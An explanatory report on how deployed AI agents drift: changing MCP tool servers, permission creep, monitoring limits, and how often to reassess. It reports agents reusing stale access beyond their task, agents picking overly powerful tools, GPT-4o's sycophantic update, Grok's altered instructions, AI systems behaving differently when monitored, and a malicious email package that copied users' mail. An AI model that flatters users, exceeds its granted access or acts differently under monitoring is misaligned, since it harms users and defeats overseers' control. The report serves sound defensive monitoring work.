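Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, downloaded 515 working servers and 9,273 past versions, about 18 per server, from NPM, a public site for software packages. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the tools that the servers originally offered and removed 22.1 per cent, a total of 54.6 per cent. The average server also gained tools, inputs and longer descriptions.

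If the retailer's 20 tools followed this pattern, about 11 would eventually change or disappear. How soon is unclear, because the study measures change from each server's first version to its last, and the servers differ in age. MCP dates from November 2024, so the changes took about two years at most. The sample may also overstate change. Liu and colleagues started with 1,461 servers and dropped the ones they could not run, many of which may have stopped changing because they were abandoned.

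Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent in the first week to 52.0 per cent in the twelfth. They blame this mainly on updates that left parts of the software incompatible. In a separate study, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), only 195 of 400 randomly chosen servers started properly, while 150 failed and 53 needed credentials.

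On 28 July 2026, a revision of MCP abolished the exchange of messages that an agent's software and a server had used to begin a session. This gave researchers another chance to see how quickly servers change. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 1,000 remote endpoints drawn at random from the registry. On both 24 October and 24 November, the researchers sent each endpoint one request in the old style and one in the new.

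| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old style only | 499 | 400 |
| Both styles | 98 | 123 |
| New style only | 29 | 26 |
| Credentials required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Four months after the revision, 73 per cent of the endpoints whose supported style could be determined still answered only the old one. Of the 422 old-style endpoints that Wang and colleagues could compare across both dates, 27 had begun to answer new-style requests. However, 17 of the 27 had required credentials for the new-style request in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding all endpoints that required credentials, 10 of 386 had changed, or 2.6 per cent in a month.

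The number of unreachable endpoints tripled, but 47 of the 119 in November were on a single host that had a connection fault. Without that host, the number would have been 72. The decline on Smithery could have a similar cause, since one change to a shared platform can disable many servers at once.

Addresses changed much less. Just before the November test, the registry listed a new address for only six of the 1,000 entries. Wang and colleagues point out that an operator can also replace the program behind an unchanged address, which their study would not detect. They requested lists of tools on both dates, but they compared only the same-day answers to two kinds of request and did not compare October's tools with November's.

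### Which changes give an agent more power

Adding a tool may let the retailer's agent do something new, whereas retiring a server may stop it from tracking parcels but doesn't give it new abilities. The studies only partly separate additions from removals.

| Change | How common | Could it widen what an agent can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry description rewritten | 36.4% of servers with several versions (Kraishan) | Not by itself |
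| Package added | 11.1% of the same servers | Possibly, depending on what the package does |
| Endpoint added | 10.4% of the same servers | Possibly, depending on what it offers |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% of the same servers | Possibly, if a different operator now receives the data |
| Original tool removed | 22.1% of tools (Liu and colleagues) | No |
| Original tool modified | 32.5% of tools | Sometimes |
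| New tool added | One of the most common changes in the same study | Yes, if it can write or reach new data |
| Endpoint unreachable | 4.0% in October, 11.9% in November (Wang and colleagues) | No |

The figure for modified tools is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues sort changes by form, such as a new description or an additional optional input, and don't record whether a tool reads or writes. A price filter on a ticket search and an "overwrite" option on a customer-record tool would both count as optional inputs. So the study doesn't show what share of the 32.5 per cent gave agents more power.

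Rewording a tool's description can also affect an agent's performance, because the model relies on that description. Liu and colleagues had an AI model revise 123 servers over five rounds and then tested agents on 201 tasks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77, so stronger models may adapt better. They estimated that rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points, compared with 0.96 for adding a tool and 0.13 for removing one.

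In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted a city name and returned all the trains. The revised description pointed the agent to another tool that supplies station codes, so it searched between only two stations and missed other trains. Its score fell from 10 out of 10 to 5, although its permissions had not changed. Rewording a tool's description can therefore make an assessor's behavioural results out of date, even if the change looks harmless in a list of permissions.

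The mix of tools has shifted towards those that take action. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing files or sending email, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and did not track changes to individual servers. The trend could come from new users choosing more powerful tools from the start, even if no existing agent gained power.

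### An email tool that began to copy the mail

In September 2025 Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that lets AI agents send email through the Postmark service, had begun to steal its users' messages. The first 15 versions worked as promised. The next version added one line of code that sent a copy of every email to the developer's server, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025). Koi Security's technology chief listed password resets, invoices and confidential documents among the material at risk.

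The developer released the harmful version on 17 September, about a week before Koi Security's report. Users downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before its removal, according to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. Koi Security puts much of the blame on the common practice of installing tools from strangers, letting them send email with the user's full authority, and having AI assistants run them hundreds of times a day without review.

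Suppose the retailer had approved this package on 1 September, after an assessor read every line of its code. The assessor would have found nothing wrong. The agent already had permission to send email, so the update needed no new permission, and the extra line could work without changing the tool's name, description or inputs. Comparing tool lists would therefore have missed the change. It would have been caught by comparing the installed package with the approved one, but MCP had no mandatory check of this kind as of March 2026, according to Shen and colleagues.

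The case involved more than drift. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package was a copy of a legitimate Postmark project and that its publisher had no connection with the company. An assessor who checked the publisher as well as the code might have rejected it on the first day. One incident is also not enough to estimate how often tools turn harmful. Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no obvious cases of hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it was not designed to find a tool that secretly copies email.

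### How an agent's permissions grow

An agent can also end up with more power than it needs when nobody revokes its old permissions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents in which people's dealings with agents went wrong. In 44 of them, the agent kept relying on authority it had been given under conditions that had since changed. In 28 of those 44, it used earlier access for activities beyond the original task. These incidents show how the problem arises, but a collection of incidents can't be used to estimate how often it does.

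*CreepScope* (2026) proposes measuring the problem by counting the steps of a task during which the agent holds a permission that it no longer needs or never needed. If the retailer's agent needs to change an address only in the second of five steps but can still do so until the end, the count is three. In tests on 12 simulated workflows, agents that received all of a task's permissions at the start averaged 26 such steps, while agents that received each permission only when they first needed it averaged 13. In both cases, 13 of the steps came after a permission's last use, and only withdrawing each permission after use eliminated them. The tests were of the measure itself, and nobody has applied it to agents in real use.

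Asking a person for permission each time gives weak protection if the person nearly always agrees. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. In a test of 544 scenarios that the paper cites, six of 11 models did so more than 30 per cent of the time.

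Many deployments may have no written baseline for permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 6,145 public configuration files for coding agents and found that only 31 stated explicit permissions. About a third of files that automate software builds, an older practice, did so. An outsider could not use the other coding-agent files to tell whether an agent's permissions had grown, though those agents may still have had limits that developers set elsewhere.

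Skills make permissions even harder to track. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with small programs, that an agent loads for a particular job. Once the user copies the folder into place, it runs with whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) examined 6,309 skills on a marketplace and found that most of the powers they use are not declared in a form users can inspect before installation. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced 3,159 skills in 856 public projects and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure. A new skill can therefore change what an agent does with its credentials without changing which credentials it has.

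### How many organisations review permissions and audit agents

Most figures on companies' practice come from surveys by vendors, which benefit if the results look bad. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reported that 43 per cent had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools on their Microsoft 365 data, while the rest had done a partial review or none. Only 22 per cent had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9 per cent let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it.

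ShareGate, another company in the Microsoft 365 business, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe. According to *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, 51 per cent had completed an organisation-wide governance review since switching on Microsoft's AI tools.

About half of organisations say they can audit what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently for the security company Illumio. Of these, 84 per cent claimed to see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. In 2025 the identity-security company SailPoint surveyed 353 IT professionals (TechRadar, *Love and hate*) and found that 52 per cent of companies could track and audit all the data that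 agents use or share (Help Net Security, *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 52 and 49 per cent is not evidence of a decline.

In Syskit's (2026) survey, 99 per cent of organisations kept Microsoft 365 audit logs, but only 27 per cent actively reviewed them with alerts. Only 4 per cent could, within an hour, give an outside auditor a complete report of who has access to what, and 55 per cent would need a day or longer. An assessor who asked the retailer for such a report could tell from the delay alone how closely anyone watches the agent's permissions.

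The survey that Zorz describes comes closest to measuring growth in agents' permissions. Seventy per cent of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This suggests that many organisations have loosened their controls, but the figure relies on respondents' memory and doesn't show how much each one loosened them. A company that stopped checking AI-written meeting notes counts the same as one that let an agent issue refunds without approval. Some companies may also have tested the agent carefully before they dropped the approval step.

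### The missing study of permission drift

No published study has followed the permissions of the same deployed agents over time, and no such study exists for cloud accounts either. It would need to record repeatedly, across many live deployments, which tools each agent could call, what its credentials gave it access to, and which of these it used. Neither the registry studies nor the surveys can show how many harmful permissions arise each month or how long they last.

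*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) provides some of the data needed to measure these changes. It collects files from public software projects that state, among other things, which files an agent may change and which actions need a person's approval. Researchers could trace how those rules loosen or tighten over time. But the files don't show what an agent's credentials let it access, and public coding projects are not very representative of other deployments, such as a company's customer-support agent.

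A study of permission drift would also need a rule for when an old permission still counts as approved, because the agent that holds it may have changed. Zhang and Zhang (*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, 2026) propose that the user set a fixed ceiling when granting access. Below that ceiling, the agent's permissions may shrink freely but grow only when specified evidence supports it. They also propose that the user define in advance which changes to the agent end the grant. If the retailer had set a read-only ceiling for the customer-record tool, the April change would have counted as a breach even during an outage.

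Nobody has yet reported what share of updates to connected tools add write access or open new data. Researchers could find out with fairly little effort by taking the 9,273 versions that Liu and colleagues collected and labelling each tool as reading or writing, much as Stein did for tools at a single date. Learning how often suppliers change the program behind an unchanged tool definition would be much harder. For a remote server, it would require the supplier's records or repeated tests of what the tool does.

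## Which changes continuous monitoring notices

An operator who checks a live AI system can look at its settings, its traffic or its outcomes. Settings are the parts of the deployed configuration that a program can read, such as the text of the instructions or a tool's permissions. Traffic is everything that passes through the system during use. For the retailer's agent, this means customers' messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls. Outcomes are the consequences for people and property, such as a parcel delivered to a thief or a customer complaint.

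A change may show up in one of these places and be invisible in the other two.

| Change to the retailer's agent | Settings | Traffic | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer gives the customer-record tool write access | Visible at the next check | Nothing until the agent overwrites a record | Nothing until someone finds a wrong record |
| A supplier rewrites the program behind the refund tool | Nothing | Visible if the tool's answers change | Visible in the accounts if amounts are wrong |
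| The model becomes too ready to agree with customers | Nothing if the model's name stays the same | Visible to a check designed for this fault | Customer satisfaction may rise |
| The email tool starts copying messages to a stranger | Visible if the retailer compares the installed package with the approved one | Nothing in the tool's answers | Nothing until someone misuses the copies |

Checks on settings are precise and take little effort, but the retailer cannot read most of the settings that its suppliers control. To check traffic, someone has to define a bad reply in advance. Outcomes can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, but usually only after it has done harm. They can also mislead, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably be pleased with the service.

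Levy and Berger list nine kinds of agent failure and propose a check for each. Many of the checks are simple, such as whether a credential still works, whether the last scheduled run succeeded and whether the agent still has an owner. Levy and Berger consider silent failures the hardest, because the agent keeps producing answers while it becomes less reliable.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report from March 2026, distinguish six kinds of monitoring:

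- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service;
- human factors, or how people interact with it and whether its output is clear and good;
- security, or whether it is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and internal rules;
- large-scale impacts, or wider effects on people's lives.

The categories come from 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 attendees from government, industry and universities. Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. The search for papers started with recommendations from the agency's own experts. The result is a good record of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

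Many difficulties arise before any software runs. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". To detect a decline in quality, an operator needs a record of the system's past performance and a threshold for action, but participants reported that both were often missing. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare live output with. Logs are scattered across machines and services, and users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some participants warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For example, a team might monitor only settings because they are easy to read.

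Workshop participants disagreed on how often to check, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Several well-known failures since then have involved human factors, including one that began while the workshops were under way.

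### Five changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all explained publicly how the behaviour of a product changed while its name stayed the same.

| Product | What changed | How long it lasted | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New training, partly based on users' ratings | About five days | Added tests for flattery; promised to let faults in behaviour block a release |
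| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised edit to the instructions | A few hours | Published the instructions; promised stricter review and a monitoring team on duty day and night |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update that brought back old instructions | 16 hours | Removed the old code; published the new instructions |
| Claude models, August–September 2025 | Three faults in the systems that run the models | Up to 30 days | Promised more sensitive tests in more places and better tools for investigating complaints |
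| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Less reasoning by default; an error that deleted earlier reasoning; a limit on length | 34, 15 and 4 days | Promised broader tests for every change to the instructions and more gradual releases |

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, under the same name. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a later update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

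Reward signals train a model to favour some answers over others. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The results generally looked good. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked the model. The trial's measures included those users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was therefore using ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

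The first warning came from OpenAI's own testers, before the release. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday usage data, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not notified customers of the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

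### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that answers users in public threads on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said an edit to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's review of such changes. Users noticed the fault and xAI corrected it within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, but the company did not explain how the edit had at first gone unnoticed. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

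An automatic check comparing Grok's instructions with the approved ones would have found the May edit the next time it ran, but it might have missed the July fault. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok relied on, and the update added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok received. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

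xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, according to an extract from its explanation published by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. One of the lines responsible told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

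The file of approved instructions could have been correct all night, because the old instructions came in through the code. To detect this kind of fault, the retailer would have to compare all the text the model receives with the approved text. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May, but publishing has a similar weakness, because outsiders who read the file can't confirm that Grok receives nothing else.

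The code update may not be the whole explanation either. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also edited the published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Anyone could read this edit before the offensive posts appeared, but reading an instruction doesn't reliably show how a model will respond to it.

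### Worse answers from the same Claude models

The three faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 were in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second was a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips, and it corrupted some of the output. The third was a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

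In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices to customers, Anthropic says one fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the causes. Anthropic admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, the company explained in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

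One commentator quoted by InfoQ criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check whether a small piece of software gives the right result. Such a test might have caught the compiler fault directly, without anyone having to notice a slight drop in the quality of whole conversations.

Faults that make requests fail are much easier to detect than the faults of 2025, which left most answers looking normal. Software can count failed requests without judging any answers. In January 2026, mismatched settings on Anthropic's servers overloaded some of them and raised error rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The disruption lasted about two hours over two incidents, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

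### Claude Code in 2026

The same company had a similar problem the following spring with Claude Code, its tool for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect the programming interface that companies like the retailer use to access the models.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so Claude no longer had access to the reasons for its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude's final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more, and text between tool calls to 25 words.

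Anthropic had tested all three changes. Its tests of the lower reasoning setting showed slightly worse performance, which it accepted in return for speed. The deletion error got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. The limit on length showed no sign of harm in weeks of testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3 per cent drop.

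Users noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The symptoms also differed between users, because each change affected a different group at a different time (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that by April some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and an AMD executive had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

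Checking the settings could have revealed the first change, which Anthropic had announced inside the program. Users could restore the old setting, but most kept the new one even after Anthropic made the choice more prominent. Telling customers about a change is therefore of limited use if they don't know how it will affect their work.

Automated review may improve. Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion error when Anthropic later gave it the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered a single error, and the reviewers already knew which change to examine.

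The five incidents became public because somebody noticed them, so they cannot show what share of changes goes unnoticed. The products also had very many users, which made faults more likely to be noticed. If a fault spoiled one reply in a thousand from the retailer's agent, the first complaint might take weeks to arrive.

### Tools that changed at the same version number

A connected tool's answers can change even when its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent a set of test requests to 59 read-only tools on 16 public MCP servers and repeated them eleven times over eleven weeks. They compared the answers, ignoring details that always change, such as timestamps. Every server kept the same recorded version number, but seven tools gave answers that differed from the original ones by more than their normal variation.

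Three of the seven report the weather, so their answers should change. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. These servers check inputs with a shared library, and their developers allow a wide range of its versions. Reinstalling the servers brought in a version of the library whose error messages had a different form.

The remaining tool recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The difference in its answers rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Two related tools on the same server stayed at 0. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the online service behind the tool but could not identify a specific cause. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases.

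Seven of the 59 tools changed (about 12 per cent), but only the documentation tool changed the substance of its answers for no obvious reason. The sample also excluded tools that write data or need a password, and favoured reputable publishers and popular servers, so it is weak evidence of how often a refund tool would change.

In ProbeID, a program resends some of the recorded requests before an agent uses a tool, and blocks the tool if its answers differ too much from the original ones. The researchers tested this check on 16 tasks, replacing genuine servers with altered copies that had identical tool descriptions. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. In a separate run with the genuine servers, the check did not block any tools.

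The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never reached the altered part. One of them calculates with stored tables of numbers, but the test requests named tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error message. More requests of the same kind would not have helped. The thorough version of the check used about 500 requests each time. A simpler version, which checked whether answers matched exactly, used at most 32 and did about as well, but it works poorly for tools whose answers normally vary.

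Wrong values did not reduce the benchmark's task success score, which was perfect with and without the altered tools. The same AI model was both the agent and the judge of its work, so this is weak evidence about what a careful person would notice. But an operator who monitored only the number of completed tasks would have found nothing wrong.

Test requests also can't reveal harm that leaves a tool's answers unchanged. The email package that secretly copied messages to its developer could have passed every check. For tools that write data, Chen and colleagues recommend testing on a separate copy that the operator can reset. Test requests to the retailer's live refund tool, for example, would pay out real money.

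### Ninety true alerts among 10,000 false ones

Another difficulty in monitoring traffic is that nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose an AI service handles 1 million conversations a day and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

About one alert in 112 is true. If each takes three minutes to review, a day's alerts take about 504 hours, which would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only ten true alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. Detection and false-alarm rates are often unknown, and Levy and Berger have not yet estimated either for the checks they propose.

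If the monitor scores each conversation, reviewers can start with the highest-scoring alerts and don't have to read them all. If 60 of the 90 true alerts were among the top 500, reviewers would find them in 25 hours. However, a new kind of fault may receive a low score because nobody designed the monitor to look for it.

A second, more careful monitor could also examine the first one's alerts. If it kept 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alerts would remain. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are similar AI models. An AI monitor can behave differently after its supplier updates it, so the operator would have to retest the monitor as well.

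Random sampling is better suited to common faults. A daily sample of 1,000 conversations would include one of the 100 bad ones only about once every ten days. But during the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, a sample of 1,000 requests to Sonnet 4 would have included about 160 affected ones. Reviewers would still have had to recognise them, which is hard when the model often recovers from its mistakes.

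The total number of alerts can reveal a change even if most of the alerts are false. Suppose an update makes another 1,000 conversations a day go wrong. The monitor would then raise about 10,980 alerts a day instead of 10,090. If conversations are independent and traffic is otherwise steady, chance would usually move the total by only about 100, so the increase would stand out. Real traffic varies more, for example after a holiday or a marketing campaign. An operator could reduce this problem by giving the update to a random half of users first and comparing the two groups on the same day.

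People still have to decide what an unusual result means. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that the company's measurements had missed, but Rao and colleagues cite concerns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale. Workshop participants asked how to divide the work between people and AI judges, and the question remains unsettled. Rao and colleagues also describe cases in which AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

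Participants also found it unclear what an operator should do after detecting an anomaly. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and xAI paused Grok's replies. The retailer could switch off its agent, but it could restore an earlier model only if the supplier still offered that model.

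## How often an assessment must be repeated

A fault that arises just after a check lasts at least until the next one. Shorter intervals reduce the time a system spends away from its baseline, but each check requires money or staff time. Participants in NIST's workshops left open how often operators should check an AI system. Reliability engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a fire alarm or a safety valve can also fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. Their formulas give a rough answer for AI deployments, and recent data show where that answer is inaccurate.

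### How much of the time a system has drifted

In the simplest model, drift arrives at random at a constant average rate of r times a year. Checks take place every T years and find all of it, and someone repairs it at once. The chance that the system still matches its baseline at a time t after a check is e<sup>−rt</sup>, where e is about 2.72. Averaging over the whole interval gives:

share of time drifted = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>) / (rT)

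If rT is small, the result is close to rT/2, because drift arises in about a fraction rT of the intervals and then lasts half an interval on average. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) uses the formula for safety equipment, where it gives the share of time during which the equipment would fail if needed. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina) uses it for stored copies of web pages that change without notice.

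Verizon found that 43.4 per cent of payment companies had every control in place at their interim check in 2020, and 14.3 per cent did in 2023. If the check came nine months after the previous approval, these figures imply that companies lapsed at a rate of roughly 1.1 times a year in 2020 and 2.6 times a year in 2023.

| Time between checks | Share of time drifted, 2020 rate | Share of time drifted, 2023 rate |
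|---|---|---|
| A year | 40% | 64% |
| Three months | 13% | 26% |
| A month | 4.5% | 10% |
| A week | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Three days | 0.5% | 1.1% |

A company counts as drifted here if even one of its many controls is out of place, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't mean the company was unsafe for 40 per cent of the year.

The nine-month figure is also an estimate. If the interim check came after six months, the yearly figure for 2020 would be 51 per cent instead of 40. Repairs also take time. If each one took ten days, a company that checked every three days would have a drifted system about 3 per cent of the time instead of 0.5. Checking hourly would barely lower that figure, and faster repairs would lower it much more.

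The model also gives every company the same rate, but the lapses in Verizon's data cluster in some companies. Suppose that 40 per cent of companies never lapsed and the rest lapsed often enough that 43.4 per cent of all companies were still intact after nine months. With yearly checks, the average company would be in a drifted state 45 per cent of the time, not much more than under a single rate. But with quarterly checks, the figure would be 21 per cent instead of 13. A single average rate can therefore make frequent checks look more effective than they are.

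Unannounced visits give a company less chance to tidy up beforehand, but random timing leaves some long gaps. According to Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas, at the 2020 rate, visits on the same date every year would leave a company drifted 40 per cent of the time. That would rise to 53 per cent if visits came at completely random times, averaging one a year, but only to 43 per cent with one visit on a random date within each year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement to this last one, in which developers know that a review could occur within an agreed period but not exactly when.

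An operator can also choose how often to check based on how much drift it will tolerate. A US Federal Railroad Administration method sets the time between inspections so that, at a chosen confidence level, no more than a certain percentage of the units in service have failed. In the simple model, a company at the 2020 rate would need a check about every 34 days to stay below 5 per cent, and every six or seven days to stay below 1 per cent.

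### A system with twenty tools

The more parts a deployment has, the sooner one of them changes. If each of the retailer's 20 tools has a 5 per cent chance of changing in a quarter, the chance that none changes is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent. Over a year it falls below 2 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that all 20 tools have not changed since the last check, the retailer would have to check them about every nine days.

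This assumes that the tools change independently. If the 20 tools came from four suppliers, and each supplier had a 5 per cent chance each quarter of changing all its tools at once, the chance of a quarter without changes would be 81 per cent. The retailer would have fewer quarters with changes, but more tools to examine in each of them.

### What a check costs

Let c be the cost of one check and h the harm that drift does per year while it lasts. Checks then cost c/T a year, and drift costs about h × rT/2. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives the best interval:

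T = √(2c / (hr))

*An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (Ling and Mi, 2004) proves this result for stored web content. The formula for equipment in *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) gives the same interval when the failure rate is constant.

For example, the retailer might expect one harmful fault a year, costing €1,000 a day until somebody repairs it. If only a full assessment at €20,000 could find the fault, the best interval would be about four months. If a member of staff could find it with a €200 test, the best interval would be 12 days, and if a program could find it for €0.50, about 15 hours. The retailer should therefore check only ten times as often when a check is 100 times cheaper.

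The retailer doesn't need very precise figures for r, c and h. A fourfold error in one of them doubles or halves the calculated interval, which raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. Kaio and Osaki compared four ways of choosing inspection dates for equipment that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The methods put the first inspection between 114 and 131 time units after the start, but their expected costs differed by less than half a per cent.

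A more serious problem is that the formula treats harm as building up steadily, which may be roughly true of undeserved refunds. But if a fault exposed the customer database, a thief could copy all of it within an hour, and a daily check would usually come too late. For such faults the retailer needs a safeguard that stops the change from taking effect, such as an approval that lapses when the configuration changes.

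### Checks that miss faults

Suppose that each check has the same chance s of finding a fault, regardless of what earlier checks found. The average delay before detection is then:

average delay = T × (1/s − 1/2)

On average, a new fault is present for half an interval before its first check, and each check that misses it delays detection by another full interval. A check that finds half of all faults therefore takes three times as long on average to detect one as a perfect check run equally often. Frequent checks can still find faults sooner than rare ones, even if each check misses more. Weekly checks that each have a one-in-five chance of finding a fault take about a month on average to detect it, while perfect quarterly checks take about six and a half weeks.

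That comparison fails if the check misses the same faults every time, as automated checks often do. Suppose the retailer's program reads only permissions, and wrong permissions make up a fifth of all faults, so its detection rate is again one in five. If it runs weekly, it finds wrong permissions in three and a half days on average, but it would miss the other four-fifths of faults even if it ran every hour.

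Engineers deal with this by combining partial tests, which find only some kinds of failure, with less frequent full tests. In a case study by Brissaud and colleagues, six sensors measure oxygen for a fire-prevention system, which works as long as any two sensors do. Technicians do partial tests, consisting of visual inspections and electronic checks, every three months and a full test every year. From the failures found at each stage, Brissaud and colleagues estimated that a partial test can detect 42 per cent of failures. With yearly full tests alone, the system would be unable to respond about 1 per cent of the time. Adding the quarterly partial tests reduced this to about 0.2 per cent. Moving the same partial tests later in the year, when undetected failures have had time to accumulate, reduced it by another tenth.
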